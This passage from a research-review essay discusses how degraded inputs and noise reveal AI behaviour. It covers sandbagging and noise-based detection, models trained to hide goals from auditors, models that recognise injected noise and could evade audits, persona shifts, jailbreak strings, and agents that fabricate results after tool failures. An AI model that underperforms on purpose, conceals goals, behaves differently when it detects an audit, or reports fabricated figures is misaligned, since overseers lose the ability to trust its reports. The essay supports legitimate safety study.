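Some of the larger ratios are also less impressive than they look. Phi-3-medium's score on AI2 rose by a factor of 10.29, and since it cannot have exceeded 100%, it must have started below 10%. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, so noise that merely scrambled the model's answers would have more than doubled its score. GSM8K is a better test because its answers are numbers that a model is unlikely to guess correctly.

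Another problem with the prompted models is that noise may make them answer correctly just by making them worse at following the instruction to answer wrongly. The models did have the ability, but only the prompt was hiding it. Password-locked models avoid this objection because nobody tells them to fail during the test.

The case of Mistral Large is the most realistic, since nobody told or trained it to fail. On 30 problems, its score rose from 66.6% to 100% with two of the noise patterns. Without noise, its written reasoning sometimes included an explicit plan to answer wrongly to stay under the threshold, so a reader could have detected the strategy from the transcript alone. In the two perfect runs, it didn't comment on the developer's incentives. The noise may have disrupted a strategy, or it may have made the model overlook the note, as it might overlook any other detail in a long prompt.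 The underperformance was also sensitive to the prompt's wording, and disappeared when the researchers deleted a short phrase about monitoring.

### Gains with nothing to hide

Later evidence challenges the first of the two principles. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) generated thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on some training problems, and let them vote on new ones. This raised the base version of OLMo 3 7B's score on a mathematics test from 31.3% to 59.3%, while voting among ordinary samples from the unaltered model reached only 36.2%. OLMo's developers publish its training data and methods, so Gan and Isola could check that nobody had trained it to underperform.

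This search is much larger than the five noise patterns that Tice and colleagues used, which may be why their honest models improved so little. Still, the result shows that a rise in score does not imply that a model was holding back. Much of the rise can come from something as trivial as formatting. In Gan and Isola's breakdown for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, 19 percentage points of the rise came from answers that had been right but in the wrong format, and 12 came from problems the model had previously got wrong.

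The gains from adding noise to a model's weights may not require changing the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bias to the model's final score for each token. This recovered the gains, and in some settings exceeded them. Making some tokens slightly more likely can evidently improve performance without uncovering anything in the weights.

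*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later tested the method on models built to be hard to catch. A red team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and a blue team had to find which ones were sandbagging. The blue team did badly, but it had not used noise. The researchers tried noise afterwards, when they already knew the answers. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on the others. That gap is about half the typical spread among the sandbagged tasks, so a single measurement is weak evidence of sandbagging. In models that were only prompted to sandbag, the ratio had been about 2.

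Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise was unreliable and could not separate sandbagging from the ordinary case of a model that nobody has yet got the best out of. The hidden ability was certainly there, because fine-tuning on one correct worked example brought the sandbagging models back to full performance. Random disturbance was just a poor way of reaching it. (Fine-tuning was not a clean detector either, since it also improved some of the honest models.)

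Adding noise to the activations has had similarly uneven results. It made Qwen2.5 7B less likely to comply when asked to do sums like a toddler who always makes mistakes, but the effect was smaller when the model could reason step by step. On a password-locked mathematics model, noise gave no improvement under the usual test settings, and only a small one when researchers allowed more randomness in the answers and picked the best of 100 noise vectors. Training the model on its best noisy answers did not really help. By contrast, searching for an effective vector instead of drawing one at random raised a password-locked model's score on a mathematics test from 3% to 23%.

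### Whether concealment breaks first

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a teammate's analysis when telling the truth would mean losing a raise of up to $100,000. The models recommended honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first. This is the opposite of what we would expect if concealment takes extra work, because a model with more time to think should then conceal more. People, unlike the models, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

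Even so, the dishonest answers were less stable than the honest ones. Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemmas, sampled new answers, and added noise to the activations. All three changes turned dishonest recommendations into honest ones much more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues suggest that dishonest answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of the model's internal space.

Part of this asymmetry would appear even if dishonesty were nothing special. If a disturbance simply made the model answer again, with an 80% chance of answering honestly, it would flip 80% of the dishonest answers and only 20% of the honest ones. In a test less open to this objection, researchers moved gradually between the internal states behind pairs of answers. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer stayed the same along all 192 paths between honest answers, compared with 161 of 192 between dishonest ones. But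 Qwen3 4B showed no such difference until the researchers added noise.

These experiments don't give the second view enough support. The models were recommending dishonesty to someone else, which is different from concealing something themselves, and their answers shifted towards honesty when they were disturbed. Yuan and colleagues studied only post-trained models, and they raise the possibility that post-training makes dishonest answers unstable. If so, the disturbance revealed an effect of post-training rather than behaviour that post-training had covered over.

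In a more direct test, researchers used a model that had been trained to have a hidden goal and not to reveal it. They added noise to its activations and asked it to explain its odd behaviour. At the best noise strength they tried, about 0.7% of responses revealed the goal, compared with 0.1–0.2% without noise. This is roughly a fivefold increase, but an auditor would still have to read more than a hundred responses, on average, to find one admission.

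The low rate may reflect how the model learned to keep its secret. Training it against disclosure could have given it something like a reflex to avoid the topic. Alcohol impairs people's planning more than their reflexes, and noise may affect models the same way. Noise might therefore more easily disrupt concealment in a model that works out during a conversation that it should hide something. The same caution applies to the models in the auditing game, which didn't need to reason about underperforming because the red team had trained them to do it. It is therefore still an open question whether concealment is fragile in models that scheme by explicit reasoning, which is the case that worries people most.

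### Scores and confessions

When noise raises a test score, anyone can check the answers. A model that solves a hard problem under noise already had most of what it needed to solve it, however strange the rest of its output. Noise can therefore help find abilities even if it works unreliably, since one verified success is enough. That success does not establish why the ability didn't show before. The model may have been sandbagging, or it may have been using the wrong format or following a bad prompt.

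A model's confession can't be checked against a known answer. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned how to keep this secret. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that any part of post-training would have encouraged such a goal. The model most likely gave the secret that a fictional AI would have. This experiment added no noise, but a model with added noise can draw on the same stories.

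The auditors of the model with the hidden goal could recognise a true admission because they knew the goal. An auditor who did not know it would have to pick out seven true admissions in a thousand responses, with no obvious way to tell them from invented ones. The relevant likelihood ratio compares how often a model with the goal admits to it under noise with how often a model without the goal would claim to have it. The fivefold increase instead compares the same model with and without noise.

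In a small experiment on Qwen2.5 7B, the prompt contained worked examples in which a square always marked the correct option. The model then faced a question where the square marked a wrong option, and it usually chose that option. When asked why, it rarely mentioned the square, but it did so more often with noise. As a control, the researchers removed the squares from the examples, and the model then never mentioned them, with or without noise. The admissions were therefore a response to something actually in the prompt.

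An evaluator could treat the shop's agent in the same way. Suppose it writes, under noise, that it inflates totals to please the manager. That is a reason to test the intact agent on complete tables and see whether its totals are too high. If they are, those totals are the evidence, and the confession only helped the evaluator find it. If they aren't, the agent probably made the confession up.

### Models that recognise the noise

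In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues cast doubt on the assumption made so far that a model cannot respond to noise as noise. They showed four open models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one sentence, and asked which it was. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Every model reached about 80% or more once the disturbance was strong enough, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

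The noise might have biased the models towards picking the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. To check this, the researchers asked the models which sentence was about a certain topic, such as animals or cities. The models still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly over a range of noise strengths that they could detect.

Naming the type of disturbance, random noise or *dropout*, was much harder. Dropout switches off activations at random, and some developers use it during training. Only Qwen3-32B showed any sign of telling the two apart without examples, and its success depended on the wording. At the highest noise level, it identified noise 89.6% of the time when the options were "masking" and "jitter", but only 15.5% of the time when they were "dropout" and "noise", because it had a strong bias towards answering "dropout".

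Fornasiere and colleagues worry that a model could use such signals to tell whether it is in training, and behave differently there. A model could likewise recognise an audit that uses noise and change its behaviour. The researchers asked the models about the disturbance directly, so their experiments do not establish that any model would notice it unprompted, let alone act on it. But if a model became more guarded whenever it detected noise, its tendency to confess would be finkish, and the audit would miss it.

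## Third view: degradation changes which character the model plays

On the third view, the shop's agent gave a false total because the fault changed who seemed to be writing. Half a table with no error message resembles a page from a badly kept ledger, and the most likely author of such a page is a careless clerk. The model then wrote what the clerk would write. The clerk is one of many characters the model can play, and a different fault might have brought out another. This explanation doesn't require anything to have been hidden beneath the Assistant.

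### The persona selection model

The most developed version of this view is the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues, which starts from what a base model must learn in order to predict text. In one of their examples, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, who secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm one. To write this well, the model has to represent what each character wants and knows.

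Post-training then provides evidence about a single character, the Assistant. Training on a reply y to a request x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x. This would explain why models trained only to write insecure code have gone on to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than most to be malicious. If the request explicitly asks for insecure code, the same training doesn't have this broad effect, because a well-meaning programmer would also comply.

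In its strictest form, the idea is that training follows Bayes' rule:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

Here c is a character, and P(c) is the weight the model gave that character before the example. Marks and colleagues think this strict form is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it is useful for working out what the view implies about fallbacks. The model's output is then a mixture over characters:

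P(text | input) = Σ_c P(c | input) × P(text | c, input)

Suppose the shop's model can play only two characters: the Assistant, who invents figures 2% of the time, and the careless clerk, who does so 60% of the time. With clean input, the Assistant has 99% of the weight, and the model invents figures in about 2.6% of runs. If a fault reduces the Assistant's weight to 70%, the rate rises to about 19%, even though neither character has changed. An evaluator who sees the higher rate has learned how easily the model stops playing the Assistant, but very little about the Assistant itself.

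Philosophers disagree about what it means for a model to take on a character. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three positions: that the model has the persona's mental states, that it simulates the persona, and that the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The mixture formula is compatible with all three.

### What chooses the character

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. On the *operating-system view*, they do, because the language model is a neutral simulation engine with no more aims of its own than the laws of physics, and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation. In a relaxed version of this view, post-training can slightly change the engine, for example by adding a filter that removes sexual content whoever is speaking.

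The *router view* adds a mechanism that selects which persona to play. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to try different personas until one holds the user's interest. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement, even if no persona had that goal.

Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In that case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened. If noise disrupted the switch, the model would answer correctly as Alice, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the noise had stopped it from lying.

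The views predict different behaviour when the usual chat cues disappear. If the operating-system view is right, the model should continue whatever kind of document the input most resembles, much as its base model would. Its fallbacks should vary with the format and serve no common aim.

A router should also produce text in some recognisable character, but it may choose the character badly. Marks and colleagues describe it as a simple mechanism that may not generalise far beyond the post-training data, so unfamiliar input could produce a persona that suits neither the document nor the user. If the choice serves an aim, it should be one we would expect from the training, such as engagement. A masked shoggoth, by contrast, could pursue the same alien aims in every format.

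### Without the usual cues

Post-trained models usually continue plain text in a way that fits the operating-system view, as when the cat poem turned into notebook metadata. The Assistant can also disappear when the chat formatting is in place. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder for text to be added later, the model replied with many lines of a Python script for calling Anthropic's models. It had apparently treated the conversation as part of a program. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, an assistant told to repeat one word many times eventually produced text resembling its original training data.

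These cases are evidence against a strong hidden agent, because such an agent could have started pursuing its own goals when it had no Assistant to play. A sufficiently cautious agent might also write metadata, so these cases are mainly evidence against a shoggoth that reveals itself when the input is strange.

Some effects of post-training persist when the input isn't a conversation. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the beginning of a document that is supposed to contain instructions for making anthrax, it always changes the subject, whereas a pure predictor would try to continue the document. On the relaxed operating-system view, a filter could explain this.

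A filter is a less natural explanation for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares base and post-trained models with and without the chat template. Adding the template did not make the base models sycophantic, and removing it did not eliminate sycophancy in any of the post-trained models. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that removing the template also removes the Assistant's habits.

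The template has more effect on how models describe themselves. Maczan found a direction in the activations of three models that separates replies with an "I'm just an AI" disclaimer from replies without one. When Gemma 2 9B ran without its template, adding this direction raised the rate of disclaimers from 52% to 75%, the same rate as with the template. The other two models also reached or passed the rates they had with their templates.

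Removing the template changes both disclaimers and talk of felt experience, but when Maczan reduced disclaimers by steering the model's activations, talk of experience mostly stayed the same. "The Assistant" may therefore be a convenient name for several tendencies that the template happens to control together, rather than a single character that it switches on.

Removing the template also makes outputs more varied, as we would expect if removing it lets the model play more characters. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), models asked for a metaphor about time mostly called it a river or a weaver, but without the template they also called it a mirror, a currency and a shadow.

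### Preferences on the user's turn

The coin-toss test is harder to reconcile with the operating-system view. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's words, it favoured the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task, whereas a neutral predictor would favour neither side.

Marks and colleagues offer two alternatives to the shoggoth explanation, which is that the preferences belong to the language model itself. The model may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like, or there may be *persona leakage*, in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, including other people's lines. If leakage is the explanation, all the agency would still belong to the Assistant, so the operating-system view could still hold. Marks and colleagues conclude that their observations as a whole give little evidence for or against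 any of the views.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the experiment on open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The 400 prompts paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones, varying the order of the tasks and which side of the coin went with each, so that any bias towards the word "heads" would cancel out. Base models were close to an even split. Among post-trained models, the bias towards the harmless task generally grew with size, though one small Gemma model slightly favoured the harmful task. Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 54%, and Qwen 2.5 14B gave it about 83%. The bias also appeared without the chat template.

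OLMo's developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of its training, so Nguyen could find where the tilt begins. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, it appeared during *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of replies with one marked as better. A sister model went through the same stages but didn't acquire the tilt. Its preference pairs were ranked by the quality of reasoning, while the first model's were ranked by the conduct of an assistant. What the model learned to prefer seems to matter more than the training method.

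Nguyen argues that the models had not simply learned something about users. Safety training contains many malicious requests, so a model that learned from it what users ask for should expect the harmful task. A further experiment also suggests this. It used versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to give reckless advice about money or extreme sports in response to ordinary, harmless questions. These versions leaned towards the harmful task. Their bias on the user's turn had changed with the Assistant's character, although nothing in the training suggested that users had changed.

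Nguyen's results still do not distinguish leakage from a change in the predictor itself. Nguyen suggests training models to play several distinct characters and checking whether the bias changes with the character.

The Assistant also stands out in how models process their own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured *entropy*, which is low when a model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads probability over many tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. When it read replies from several models to the same questions, its entropy was lowest on its own, especially in the Assistant's turn. The base model did not show this difference. Entropy was also lower when the model read text while in the same persona that had written it, and lowest when that persona was the default Assistant.

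Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this as a move from simulating a character to *enacting* one, in which the model treats the text as its own actions. *role playing vs self modelling* gives a reason to expect this move. A model that believes it is an AI assistant will find that its experience mostly fits that belief, whereas one that believed it was John F. Kennedy would keep encountering programming tools and users, and would be unable to telephone his wife.

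If the Assistant is privileged in this way, the mixture formula needs to give it a large initial weight, and some degradation will be too mild to displace it. Text that the model would not have written makes its predictions less certain, which makes unlikely continuations, and perhaps unlikely characters, more probable. The experiment suggests that this may be the first effect of a foreign or corrupted context.

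### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can also look for a change of character inside the model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 character types, from editor and jester to ghost and hive, and had each model answer 240 questions under five different instructions to play each character. Another model removed the answers that were not sufficiently in character. For each character, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations across the remaining answers, which gave a vector r. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers as the Assistant, which gave a vector a. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between the Assistant and the average character:

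v = a − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ

The sum is over the n characters that the model played fully, without mentioning that it was an AI. A new answer's position along v indicates how closely the model is acting like the Assistant.

Any character would differ from the average of the others, so the formula alone does not make v special. But Lu and colleagues also computed the direction along which the characters varied most, and it was similar to v in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were at one end, and ghosts and bards at the other. Part of this axis also exists before the training that produces the Assistant. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant's end, the models completed "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings.

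Pushing the post-trained models the other way made them less likely to stay in the Assistant character. When Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After a moderate push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under an extreme push, Llama and Gemma adopted a theatrical, mystical style, whatever the question.

Anthropic suggests in its summary of the study that this mystical style may be what average role-playing looks like at the extreme. The formula supports this, because subtracting v from the activations removes the Assistant and adds the average of the other characters. The style would then be an average, as on the first view, but of characters instead of words. It may also be an artefact of strong steering, which, like noise injection, can produce activations that no real input would, so a fault might never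 make a model speak this way.

Ordinary conversations can move a model along the axis without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind for each pair of models. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but drifted away when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message predicted more than half of the variation in the model's position, but only about a tenth of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. A model that has drifted may therefore come back. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of illegal share tips. After several ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

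Drift matters because models far from the Assistant gave harmful answers more often, although the particular character made a difference. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon was much more willing to cause harm. To test whether the position itself affected behaviour, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations h from falling below a minimum τ along the axis:

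h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. The formula raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. Applying it across several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that impose a dangerous persona, without reducing scores on tests of ability.

This is the best evidence that changes of character really happen inside a model and affect what it does. But every conversation in the study was well formed, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning. The results may even be evidence against a change of character in the shop's agent, because bounded, technical requests kept models closest to the Assistant, and adding up refunds is clearly that kind of request.

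### Panic and distress

A model may be more likely to behave unusually when a task keeps going wrong. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game *Pokémon Blue* using screenshots and data from the game's memory. Marks and colleagues cite the report's finding that the model sometimes expressed panic during the game, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

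Panic is hard to explain as something the developers rewarded, since it appears to go with worse play. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model portrays the Assistant as human-like and predicts that a human in the Assistant's position would panic. But the link between panic and bad reasoning is only a correlation, and a difficult stretch of the game could have produced both.

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied distress under more controlled conditions. They gave nine models from seven families impossible puzzles and ordinary questions, and rejected every answer. Another model rated the distress in each reply's language from 0 (none) to 10 (complete breakdown). After eight turns of an impossible puzzle, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B contained a reply rated 5 or higher, compared with fewer than 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.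 One of Gemma's milder replies was "Why is my brain struggling?" In the worst, it gave up and wrote in capital letters with long rows of sad faces.

An ordinary evaluation with only one turn per question could easily miss this. Gemma's average rating was 1.5 on the first turn and rose to 5.5 by the eighth. With everyday requests instead of puzzles, no model reached 5 before the third turn.

The base models help show where the distress comes from. Soligo and colleagues gave base and post-trained models the beginnings of replies and measured distress in the continuations. The base models of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed broadly similar levels. Post-training made Gemma more prone to distress and the other two less so. From a neutral beginning, the post-trained Gemma became highly distressed in 6% of continuations, its base model in 2%, and the post-trained Qwen and OLMo in none.

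On a simple version of the second view, all three post-trained models would show the same distress, because training would be covering over similar tendencies in their base models. The results fit the persona view better, but they don't suggest a change of character. If Gemma's Assistant is an anxious character and OLMo's is a calm one, repeated failure shows how each model's usual character behaves in bad circumstances. The fallback is then good evidence about the Assistant itself, unlike in the shop example, where the model slipped into playing a clerk.

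Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, and that puzzles were nothing to take personally, lowered its average distress rating in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of its replies still scored 5 or higher. Training worked better than prompting. A single round of DPO on 280 pairs of distressed and calm replies to number puzzles cut the share of highly distressed replies from 35% to 0.3%, including on questions unrelated to numbers.

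The retrained model could avoid a spiral of distress but could not reliably recover once one had begun. When Soligo and colleagues had it continue an extremely distressed reply from the middle, 38% of its continuations were still highly distressed, about the same as for the base model. We would expect this on the persona view, because a half-finished outburst is strong evidence about which character is speaking. A simpler explanation is that distressed text is usually followed by more distressed text. Soligo and colleagues leave open whether the outbursts reflect internal states, role-play or learned patterns of frustrated writing.

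### A different character or a bad portrayal

Some inputs produce strange behaviour without suggesting any character. Researchers have used systematic search to find strings of apparent gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. It is hard to see why such a string would be evidence that the Assistant is a person who helps with crimes.

Marks and colleagues agree, and reply that these strings exploit bugs in the language model. In their view, the model still portrays the Assistant, but badly. The search selects strings that make a reply open with agreement, such as "Sure". Once the Assistant appears to have agreed, the most likely continuation is that it helps.

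They treat some ordinary mistakes the same way. Suppose a character in a story declares that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may have chosen the number for a purpose outside the story, such as sending readers a coded message. Only the last explanation would count against the persona view.

This reply does make the view harder to refute. When a fault changes a model's behaviour, a defender can say that the model switched to another character, that the Assistant reacted as a person would, or that the portrayal went wrong. For example, the shop agent may have given a false total because the model was playing a careless clerk, because it was playing a flustered Assistant, or because it failed to play the Assistant correctly. Like the first view, this one yields a prediction only when its defender specifies in advance which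 of these effects a particular fault will have.

Part of the reply is easy to test. If the gibberish matters only because it produces an agreeable opening, the opening should also elicit harmful answers without the gibberish. Marks and colleagues note that it often does, since people commonly get them by writing the first few words of a helpful response themselves.

The Assistant Axis could help with the remaining cases. If gibberish changes the character, the model's activations should move away from the Assistant, and holding them in place should restore the refusal. If gibberish only spoils the portrayal, the activations might stay where they were. The axis would miss some changes of character, though, because a careless accountant could be just as close to the Assistant as a careful one.

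For the shop's agent, a behavioural test may be more informative. After the agent has reported the false total, the evaluator can give it a complete table in the same conversation, along with some unrelated tasks that call for care. If the model is playing a careless clerk, it should be careless with those too. If it handles them as well as it does in a fresh conversation, the missing rows probably misled the usual Assistant.

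## Fourth view: the fault decides the behaviour more than the model does

Suppose the shop's owner replaces the agent with one built on a different model, while the database still returns only 200 of the 400 refunds. If the fourth view is right, the new agent will report the same false total, because an agent's fallback depends mainly on the input the fault leaves it with. The shop's log would then be better evidence about the database than about the model.

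Deadlines, threats and misconfigured tests could also affect behaviour more than the model's character does, but tool failures are the easiest case to study because experimenters can change the fault and keep everything else the same.

### Nine faults and four agents

Kaynar and colleagues tested agents on real files, databases and web requests. They wrote 30 tasks, each with a known answer and a second way to find it if the first tool failed. They then made one tool call go wrong, in whichever of nine ways suited the task. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on about half of retries, and the other six faults never cleared. The four agents used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each completed 525 runs with a fault, for a total of 2,100. The table gives the outcomes for all four agents combined.

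| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
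| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data, the fault used in the shop, led to far more fabrication than anything else. The true effect is probably larger than the measured 38.3%, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred (the reply might have had only one row, for example).

Denied permission produced more honest failures than any other fault, partly because agents hardly ever found another way to the right answer. Among failed runs alone, which is a fairer comparison, fabrications still made up 63% of failures with partial data and 16% with denied permission. But the other eight faults all led to fabrication much less often than partial data did, and at similar rates to one another.

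### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that when a fault was permanent, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%. Agents that repeated it once or not at all fabricated in 20.7%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents made things up because failed attempts had used up their steps and filled their context with error messages.

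They call the mechanism *silent ingestion*. The agent immediately accepts faulty data, without retrying or mentioning the fault, and bases its answer on them. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Too few agents repeated the call more than once to show whether doing so would have helped.

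These counts don't show that the returned data caused the fabrication, since the agents that retried may simply have been more careful. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 27 of the tasks, in which they broke the same tool at the same point and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned a misleading partial result, in 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty one, and in 16.0% when it reported that the data was unavailable. This is the best evidence for the fourth view, because the same models doing the same tasks fabricated more than twice as often when given a misleading partial result as when told the data was unavailable.

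Fabrication also depends on whether the agent writes out its reasoning. When the researchers had agents issue tool calls directly, without written reasoning, the share of correct answers stayed at about 46%, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. An agent that writes out its reasoning has a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

An instruction never to fabricate helped less. It lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate was 40%, slightly higher than without the instruction. An agent can't follow the instruction if it hasn't detected that data is missing. Even when a stronger model supervised the agent and used code to check its figures against the tools' replies, fabrication with partial data only fell to 32.1%. The shop's false total would pass such a check because it is the correct sum of the rows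 the agent received.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes silent failures outside the laboratory, in a personal-assistant system that had been running about 40 scheduled jobs since March 2026. Wu calls the most dangerous ones *fail-plausible*, because the language model turned an error into a fluent, believable report and delivered it to the user.

### Signalled and unsignalled failures

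The agents in those experiments could often recover by another route, so the results mix skill at recovery with honesty about failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made recovery impossible. They wrote 1,024 questions, such as a request for a bank account balance, about 16 fictional company systems. The model had to call a tool, but the tool always returned something unusable, even when the model retried.

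Two of the eight types of failure were *signalled*, meaning the tool's reply carried an error status. The other six were *unsignalled*, meaning the status was "ok" but the value was missing, out of date, unreadable or blacked out.

Sethi and colleagues counted a reply as dishonest if it stated a value without any warning, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason. For example, "I am not able to access account balances" is a false reason if the tool exists to look up balances. Their main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that the tool was supposed to answer. With a typical deployment prompt, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 14.10% of replies were dishonest. The rate was 0.0% for both types of signalled failure. For unsignalled failures, it ranged from 3.5%, when the reply broke off before the value, to 45.3%, when "[REDACTED]"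 replaced the value.

The 45.3% may overstate the problem. The researchers counted repeating an unusable value as fabrication, the same as inventing a balance of $4,182.30. A customer who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" gets a poor answer but is unlikely to be misled.

Truncated replies were the most dangerous fault in one study and the least dangerous unsignalled fault in the other. In the first, Kaynar and colleagues' agents still had rows they could add up, whereas in the second, the reply Gemini received was cut off before the only value it needed. A fault seems to cause fabrication when it leaves something that can pass for an answer.

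Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the prompt requiring the model to write a line declaring the retrieval either OK or FAILED before answering. They describe the instruction as a single sentence, but it is a short paragraph that also lists the kinds of result that count as failures. The dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 replies improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to verify the tool's result, without naming a failure state, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. They conclude that the model mainly lacked an approved alternative to answering. Llama 2 likewise stopped inventing answers to unfamiliar trivia questions once its fine-tuning data included "I don't know".

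The instruction also helped, though less completely, when the researchers added it to the prompts of three widely available agent frameworks. With CrewAI's prompt, the dishonest rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. But every tool in the benchmark was broken, so these results cannot show whether the instruction also makes a model declare failure when its data is fine.

### The same error, delivered differently

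Even the position of an error message can change what an agent does. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They kept the wording of each error fixed and varied where it appeared in the conversation. The models ran without randomness, so differences in the next action came from the error's position.

Some errors were temporary, and the right response was to repeat the call. When the error message stayed in the tool's reply, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers deleted the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, those five almost always responded correctly.

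For permanent errors, where the right response was to stop and tell the user, the same rearrangement could do harm. When the researchers deleted the failed call and added a note about it to the user's earlier message, including that retrying was useless, Llama 3.3 70B stopped only 2% of the time. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. Adding "Do not call any tool again" to the note in the earlier message made no difference for Llama 3.1 8B, which stopped in none of 60 cases.

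Woo and colleagues also gave a coding agent six small tasks that required data from a service, and had the service refuse access. The agent wrote a file of made-up results in two of six runs with Qwen3 8B and in three of six with Qwen3 32B. When a note in a new user message told the agent to report the problem, it did so in all 12 runs and wrote no such file. The sample is tiny, but it shows that an agent can fabricate results after an explicit refusal, and that a user message can stop it from doing so.

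These results support the fourth view, since someone reading the logs would hardly expect the position of a note to matter so much. They also show its limits, because the effect was large mainly in certain models. Without Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, the average difference between the two placements almost disappeared.

### How much the model matters

Kaynar and colleagues compared the influence of the fault and the model with a statistic called *eta squared*, the share of the total variation in an outcome that lies between groups:

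η² = Σ_g n_g (p_g − p)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − p)²

Here yᵢ is 1 if run i ended in fabrication and 0 otherwise, p is the overall fabrication rate, and p_g is the rate among the n_g runs in group g. Grouping the runs by fault type gave an η² of 0.061, and grouping them by model gave 0.038. The fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation as the model did, but the two together explained only about a tenth of it.

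Small values of η² are normal for yes-or-no outcomes and can hide large differences. Suppose one model fabricates in 10% of runs and another in 30%. The overall rate is 20%, the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the variance between the models is 0.1² = 0.01, so η² is about 0.06. The difference between the models accounts for about 6% of the variance, even though one fabricates three times as often as the other.

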